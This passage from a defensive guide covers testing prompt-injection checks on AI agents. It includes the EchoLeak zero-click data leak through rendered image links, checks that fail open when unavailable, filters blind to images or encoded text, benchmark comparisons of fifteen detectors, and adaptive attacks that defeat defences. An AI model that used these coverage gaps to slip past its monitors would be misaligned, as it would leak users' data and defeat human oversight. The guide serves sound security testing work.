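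#### Where tracking origins stops helping

Suppose the manager tells the assistant to pay whatever an invoice says. The account number must come from an untrusted document, so a rule based on origin must either refuse every such payment or let some through. In 1,296 runs of their own system, Garby and colleagues found only two successful attacks, both of this kind. They had let the planning model mark some untrusted data as acceptable in advance, which helped the system complete more tasks. Without that permission, the system blocked the attack but couldn't do the legitimate task either.

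Tags can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced every attack that still succeeded to a handover in which one agent put untrusted data into its instructions to another, which treated those instructions as coming from its user. When they sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded. Auto mode has a similar problem because sub-agents treat the main agent's instruction as a user message. Anthropic therefore checks each task before the main agent hands it over, while the original request is still available for comparison.

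For agents that work by clicking, Foerster and colleagues had the planner write out possible branches in advance, such as one for a cookie banner appearing. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A deceptive page could no longer add actions to the plan, but it could still mislead the agent into taking the wrong branch.

### When the display reads the answer differently

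An answer can do harm without any tool call. The model usually writes its answer in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window turns into headings, links and images. If the filter recognises fewer kinds of link than the window does, it may approve as plain text something the window turns into a working link. Images are riskier than links because the window may load them without a click. Loading an image sends a request to an outside server, and the image's address can contain private data.

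EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single email could make the assistant leak private data without any action by the user, despite an injection classifier and a step that removed links.

Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Willison (2025) wrote on 11 June that Microsoft had rolled out a fix. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in real attacks and that customers didn't need to do anything.

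Operators who build their own assistants can apply the same-form condition to outgoing text. The software should parse the answer exactly as the chat window will, list every address the window could open or load, and remove any that aren't approved. In the pump example, the approved addresses might be the shop's order page and the firm's own sites. Chrome has a similar fixed rule that restricts addresses the model writes to known, public ones. Turning off automatic loading of outside images is simpler, and users rarely lose much by it.

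### Checking an answer while the model is writing it

Many assistants display an answer as the model writes it, so developers must choose between checking the answer in pieces and waiting to check it whole. Suppose the answer about the pump is 300 tokens long and the model writes 50 tokens a second. A check on the complete answer can start only after six seconds, and the manager sees nothing until it finishes. If the software checks each 50-token piece separately, the first words can appear after one second plus the time for a short check.

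However, the early check has less text to work with. One piece might list the pump at $580, within budget, and a later one might add $45 for delivery. Each piece looks fine alone, but together they put the purchase over the limit. The check could connect the two by rereading everything written so far whenever a new piece arrives, but only after the manager had read the first part. For six pieces of 50 tokens each, this means reading 50 + 100 + 150 + 200 + 250 + 300 = 1,050 tokens instead of 300. A false alarm in any of the six checks could also cut off a harmless answer halfway.

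Deleting text from the screen doesn't undo a disclosure. If the chat window has already loaded an image, the outside server has received the request. The software can display ordinary words immediately, but it should hold back each link and image until it has received and checked the whole item. It should never run a tool call from partial text, because the amount or the recipient may come last. If even one sentence could do serious harm, as with an assistant that has access to personnel files, it is worth waiting to check the whole answer before showing any of it.

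### What a human approver has to see

A person's approval covers an action only if the person was shown what the action will do. The prompt "Continue with the purchase?" leaves out everything a manager would need to judge the purchase. Technical prompts can be just as unhelpful. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes users of coding agents who face long chains of commands but want to decide something like whether the agent may change files in a certain folder.

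Suppose the pump's total comes to $625 with delivery, so the assistant needs the manager's permission to exceed the limit. Its request could contain the following.

| What the manager sees | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Total of $625: $580 for the pump and $45 for delivery, $25 above the limit | The firm pays the total, and the manager had agreed to at most $600 |
| The supplier's name and full account number, with a note on whether they match the firm's records | A familiar name can appear with the wrong account |
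| Model number and quantity | The same money could buy a cheaper pump |
| The source of each value, such as "price from the supplier's website" | The manager can see which details an outsider supplied |
| Whether the firm can cancel the order or recover the payment | A mistake that can't be undone deserves more care |

The software should take these values from the tool call itself and then execute exactly that call. It shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction may describe the payment misleadingly. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input for much the same reason. The approval also needs an expiry time.

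*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Prudentia that treats approving an action and trusting the data behind it as separate decisions. If an account number arrives by email, the manager might confirm that it belongs to the supplier without agreeing to any payment. Approving one payment also shouldn't add the account to the firm's trusted list.

Even a clear permission request fails if people stop reading it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

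Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no projects at risk, so an office manager spending the firm's money might well be more careful. The decline over a session is still a good reason to ask rarely. Fixed rules can approve a $580 order to a known account and refuse a payment to an unknown one without asking anyone. The manager then has to decide only cases such as the $25 overrun, where the question is whether the pump is worth the extra money.

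## Testing a check where it is installed

A vendor's documentation describes what a check can do, but only a test on the installed system can show whether the check in the office manager's firm receives the customer reviews, because that depends on how the firm connected it. The operator should test what content the check receives before testing how accurate it is.

### Comparing the checked copy with the used copy

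The operator runs some ordinary tasks and records two versions of every item: the text that the check scored and the text that the model received. Both versions need the same identifier so that software can pair them. If their hashes match, nobody has to read them. If they differ, a comparison program can list the differences, which the operator then has to explain. Labels that the prompt template adds are expected, but a missing review is not. An item that appears only in the model's record bypassed the check.

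The software should log the checked copy as late as possible. If it logs the supplier's page before the classifier's tokeniser cuts it, the log will contain 10,000 tokens even though the classifier scored only 512. The software can instead turn the scored tokens back into text and log that.

With a hosted check, the operator has to rely on what the service reports. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* describes two counts returned with a verdict, the number of characters the guardrail covered and the total. AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage* describes the same counts for images. A result of 8,000 out of 40,000 characters means the guardrail did not cover all the text. But if the browsing tool sent the service only the first 8,000 characters of the page, the result could be 8,000 out of 8,000, so the operator should also compare the total with the length of the page text the model received.

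Complete logs hold confidential data. Once the tests are over, hashes and lengths are usually enough for everyday monitoring.

### Placing a harmless marker

Since the early 1990s, antivirus software has had a standard installation test, a harmless 68-character file that most products flag by convention. EICAR, the European antivirus institute, publishes the file. Its *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR also offers the file inside a zip archive and inside two nested archives, so that users can find out how many layers of archive their scanner can check.

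For an agent, the marker can be a random code word that contains no instruction. A prompt-injection classifier is unlikely to flag such a word, so the operator looks for it in the two records instead. Putting a different code word in each position lets the operator test many positions in a few runs.

| Where the code word goes | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The first and last sentences of the supplier's page | Whether the check loses either end of the text |
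| Just before and just after each documented limit | Whether the limit is where the documentation puts it |
| A review that a script loads | Whether the check and the model use the same version of the page |
| The price list as a PDF, a spreadsheet and a scan | Whether the check can read each file type the agent accepts |
| A photograph of the pump, as visible lettering | Whether the check receives images |
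| A tool description, a saved memory and an error page | Whether the check covers text that is not ordinary tool output |

If a code word appears only in the model's record, there is a gap in the check's coverage. If it appears in neither record, an earlier step removed it, as it should for text beyond the browsing tool's own limit. The operator should still confirm that the word was in the source.

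Each file type is worth testing separately because coverage can vary within one product. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a screening service that can read PDFs and the common Microsoft Office formats. The service doesn't screen pictures embedded in files or decode Base64, and it checks only the first 256 web addresses. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the built-in connection to Google's agent platform doesn't support documents, so customers have to call the service directly to screen them. Someone who had read only the overview would wrongly expect this connection to screen the supplier's PDF price list.

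*The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the antivirus testing standards association AMTSO, warns that the antivirus test file shows only that a program is installed and active, not that it is configured properly or detects any real virus. Likewise, a code word shows that text arrived, but not that the right detector examined it. For example, Microsoft says that applications must mark off documents with delimiters in the prompt for its service to detect attacks in them. Without delimiters, the text could reach the service and still escape that detector.

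After the code words, the operator should therefore send one obvious injection from a public benchmark along each route in a test account. This also shows whether a detection has any effect. For example, when customers switch on Google's project-wide settings for its agent platform, the default mode logs violations without blocking them.

### When the check is slow or unavailable

Some services let a request continue if the check itself fails. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, Azure OpenAI completes the request without it. The response still has the usual success code, and the only sign that it was not filtered is an error entry in the filter results. Microsoft recommends looking for this entry as a best practice. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, Google's agent platform also skips it and continues.

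Software that looks only for a "block" signal would treat these cases as "allow". Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of test software, recommends counting skipped checks separately from clean results. An application that calls Model Armor directly can do this because Google Cloud returns one field with the filters' result and another showing whether all, some or none of the filters ran. "No match" counts as a clean result only if all of them ran.

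To test what happens when a check returns no verdict, the operator copies the system and gives the copy a dummy payment account. The operator then cuts the connection to the check, delays its reply past the time limit, and makes it return an error. Each time, the software should record that it has no verdict, and the payment tool should block the payment. For a task that only compares prices, the firm might accept a warning instead.

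Even if a check fails on only 0.1% of tool outputs, 1,000 in every million go unchecked. Long documents may be overrepresented among these, since they take the longest to check and are the most likely to time out. The delay test should therefore include the longest document the agent accepts.

### Separating the check's blocks from the model's refusals

A test of the whole pipeline can pass even if the check does nothing, because the model may refuse a harmful request by itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* with models that accept both text and images. They sent 100 harmful requests as text and then as pictures of the same words. Two text-only classifiers blocked 100 and 81 of the text requests but none of the pictures, and both also let through 200 harmless pictures. A classifier that gives the same verdict on 300 such different items is receiving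 none of their content. Here, the software had dropped the images before calling the classifiers.

The overall refusal counts largely hid the problem. On one model, the pipeline with a text-only classifier refused 91 of the 100 pictures, and the pipeline with an image-reading classifier refused all 100. But the text-only classifier produced none of the 91 refusals in its pipeline, while the image-reading classifier produced 99 of the 100 in its own.

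Separating the check's blocks from the model's own refusals takes almost no work. The software returns a fixed message whenever the check blocks something, and the tester counts exact matches of that message. Any other refusals come from the model. These counts don't measure how much harm the check prevents, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. To measure that, the tester has to repeat the test with the check switched off.

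Zhang and colleagues also found that test software can give a check an unrealistic advantage. One classifier blocked 28 to 30 of 100 encoded requests when it read them as the model received them, but 98 when the test software supplied the original wording, which no deployed check would have. They found the same weakness in the design of several published test programs. A test has to send each item through the installed pipeline so that the check receives what it would receive in use.

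### Fifteen detectors on replayed tool outputs

Firms often choose a prompt-injection detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu compared fifteen detectors and two model judges to test whether those scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent.

The AgentDojo benchmark includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and saved the 339 outputs exactly as an agent would receive them. These outputs are clean because no attacks had been inserted. Liu then placed an attack text at every point the benchmark provides for one and ran the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from its clean version.

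Liu tried a simpler method, searching the outputs for the attack text, but it labelled many injected outputs as harmless. AgentDojo breaks long lines differently when it formats an output, so the search failed to find the text and correct alarms looked like false ones.

Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu put them in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test set, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and programming answers rather than in the outputs of an agent's tools.

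Liu measured the detection rates with each detector's cut-off set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless items in the same set. A firm would have to choose its cut-off beforehand, so these rates somewhat overstate what it would achieve. The last two columns instead use each detector's default cut-off and count a task as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped |
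|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TestSavant-L | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% | 3.2% | 10.3% |
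| JasperLS | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% | 31.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% | 12.1% | 34.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 69.1% |
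| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – | – |

PIGuard was the best of fifteen detectors on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01 (1 would mean the same order). Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28. Fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but anyone who relies on one published score could choose badly.

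False alarms were more predictable. Detectors that often flagged harmless outputs on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.67. But results on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on agent outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a two-word message confirming a password change.

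#### The role of training data

PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA items. The test used different attack texts, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of documents.

Training a detector on an attack's wording did not by itself help it catch the attack. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used on τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found no attack text from any of the benchmarks in its training data. Its developers had trained it on tool outputs and documents with planted instructions.

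Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. The evidence is consistent with this, but only these two detectors had enough published data for an audit, and the audit covered only exact copies. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper about a commercial detector, warns that the best-known public test sets are almost certainly in the training data of the language models that developers use to build detectors. It also finds that developers publish false-positive rates less often than the other usual measures.

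One safeguard is to train a detector on several datasets and test it on one left out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses this method but cautions that even a good result doesn't guarantee safety in use, because real traffic changes and attackers invent new methods. Tests on chat messages can't replace testing a check where it is installed either. *INFUSE* (2026) ran more than 41,000 simulated attacks on agents and found that safety classifiers designed for conversations transfer poorly to attacks hidden in an agent's surroundings.

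#### Settings, blind spots and fixed attacks

In Liu's test, small changes in settings greatly changed Sheltron's false alarm rate. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and the rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other". It rose to 69.7% when Liu also gave Sheltron the user's request, an option its documentation doesn't mention. Operators should therefore test the exact configuration they will run.

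Most detectors also caught few attacks of certain types. Some BIPIA attacks ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. The Qwen-based judge caught only 1% of attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question. Liu had asked the judges about unrequested actions and tasks, so a different question might have worked better.

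All the attacks came from public benchmarks, and nobody had adapted them to a particular detector. An attacker who could try several wordings would keep those that got through, so Liu regards the detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates depend on the data rather than on an attacker, and both agent benchmarks use simulated records that are tidier than real web pages.

The office manager's firm can use the replay method on its own assistant. It would save the tool calls from some ordinary purchases, run them against a copy of the supplier's page, and then run them again after adding a test review.

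### Filters between the agent and its tools

A detector can only keep or drop an output, whereas a filter can rewrite it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested two filters, both language models that know the user's task. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from the agent's tool calls. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool output to remove any text that looks like an injection. The table shows the filters' results on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent.

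| Filter | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 58% |
| Prompt-injection detector | 41% | 8% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 18% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58% | 0% |

The Sanitizer did best. Adding the Minimizer reduced task completion by another 16 percentage points and stopped no more attacks because the Sanitizer had left none, but it might still help if the Sanitizer missed something. The paper's tables show that 16.3% of attacks succeeded on Agent Security Bench and 0.3% on InjecAgent, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks tested in the abstract. They attribute the Agent Security Bench result to its scoring, which counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack even when the tool does something harmless.

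Unlike a detector, a rewriting filter changes the text the model receives, so the tester also has to confirm that the pump's price, model number and delivery charge come through unchanged. The Sanitizer repeatedly worsened results on nine AgentDojo tasks. The researchers traced two of these failures to information it had removed and seven to mistakes by the agent.

#### Flaws in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that flaws in the benchmarks distorted some results. In several AgentDojo tasks, the planted attack replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack. Another task required a user's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message plus a second one also failed. After corrections, an undefended agent completed 72% of tasks under attack, up from 61%.

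Agent Security Bench had a larger problem because it added the attacker's tools to the set available for each step, even when the agent hadn't chosen them. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A model that called every available tool also got a full score on the benchmark.

InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. On τ-bench, a prompt-injection detector stopped every attack, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 52% to 7%.

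A firm's own tests can have the same flaws. A tester who adds a malicious review to the supplier's page must leave the price and delivery terms in place. The tester should then record separately whether the assistant bought the right pump and whether it followed the instructions in the review.

### Attackers who adapt to the check

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers can defeat many published defences by adapting to them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues saw this effect on their own filter, the Sanitizer. In AgentDojo's messaging tasks, the attack success rate rose from 0% with the standard attacks to 30% after they added harder ones, some of which they had adapted to the filter.

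Some defences lose much less protection than others when attacks are tailored to them. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, tested five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on one agent. Only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls by policy, kept its protection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50% against defences that had done well on fixed attacks, including PIGuard. The 50% comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate across all cases would probably be lower.

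A failed attempt to break a check is weak evidence that the check is strong. *RAISED* describes an automated adaptive attack that, in most of its training runs, never succeeded. The paper does not report this as evidence of robustness, because the attack program may have failed to learn.

The number of attempts also matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% by model. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation, which a customer writing a review normally can't. But even at 0.5% per attempt, someone making 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test report should therefore state how many attempts the testers made and what they knew about the check.

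### How many alarms are real

Suppose a firm's agents read a million tool outputs a year, and 100 of them contain an injection. The firm uses a detector that catches 82.2% of injections, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, and flags 1% of harmless outputs.

| | Injected outputs | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 82 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 18 | 989,901 |

Only 82 of about 10,080 alarms are real, or one in 123. A person spending one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours to review them all, and 18 injections would still get through. The same detector would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of injected and harmless outputs, where almost 99% of its alarms would be correct.

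*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about network intrusion detectors. When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. For the firm, catching all 100 injections would add only 18 real alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false ones. If the firm lowers the rate by using a stricter cut-off, it should also measure how many more attacks the detector misses.

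Placement also changes these figures. If one output in 100 from a site with open reviews contained an injection, about 45% of the alarms there would be real, so a person could reasonably review them.

Showing that a check has a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. If a check raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless outputs, we can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below 3/*n*. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, which is consistent with any rate up to about 0.9%. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the firm would need about 30,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm, and these should come from many different pages.

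### Acceptance list for a reviewer

Before approving the installation, a reviewer should ask the operator for the following evidence.

1. **Routes:** a list of every way text reaches the model and every way a tool can start, with the check that covers each one.
2. **Matching copies:** paired records from ordinary tasks, with a reason for every difference between the text the check scored and the text the model received.
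3. **Markers:** results for each position, length limit and accepted file type, with no code word that reached the model but missed the check.
4. **Failures:** a record of what each tool did when the check was unreachable, slow or returned an error. Tools that can spend money or send out data must have refused to act.
5. **False alarms:** the number of the firm's own harmless outputs in the test, the share the check flagged, and the share of tasks this would have stopped.
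6. **Detection:** the share of attacks caught at the cut-off the firm will use, on material the detector's developers didn't train on. The count must exclude the model's own refusals.
7. **Adaptive testing:** who tried to get past the check, how many attempts they made, what they knew, and which fixed limit applies if an attack succeeds.
8. **Repeat tests:** the versions and settings of every component, and a named person who repeats the tests when any of them changes.
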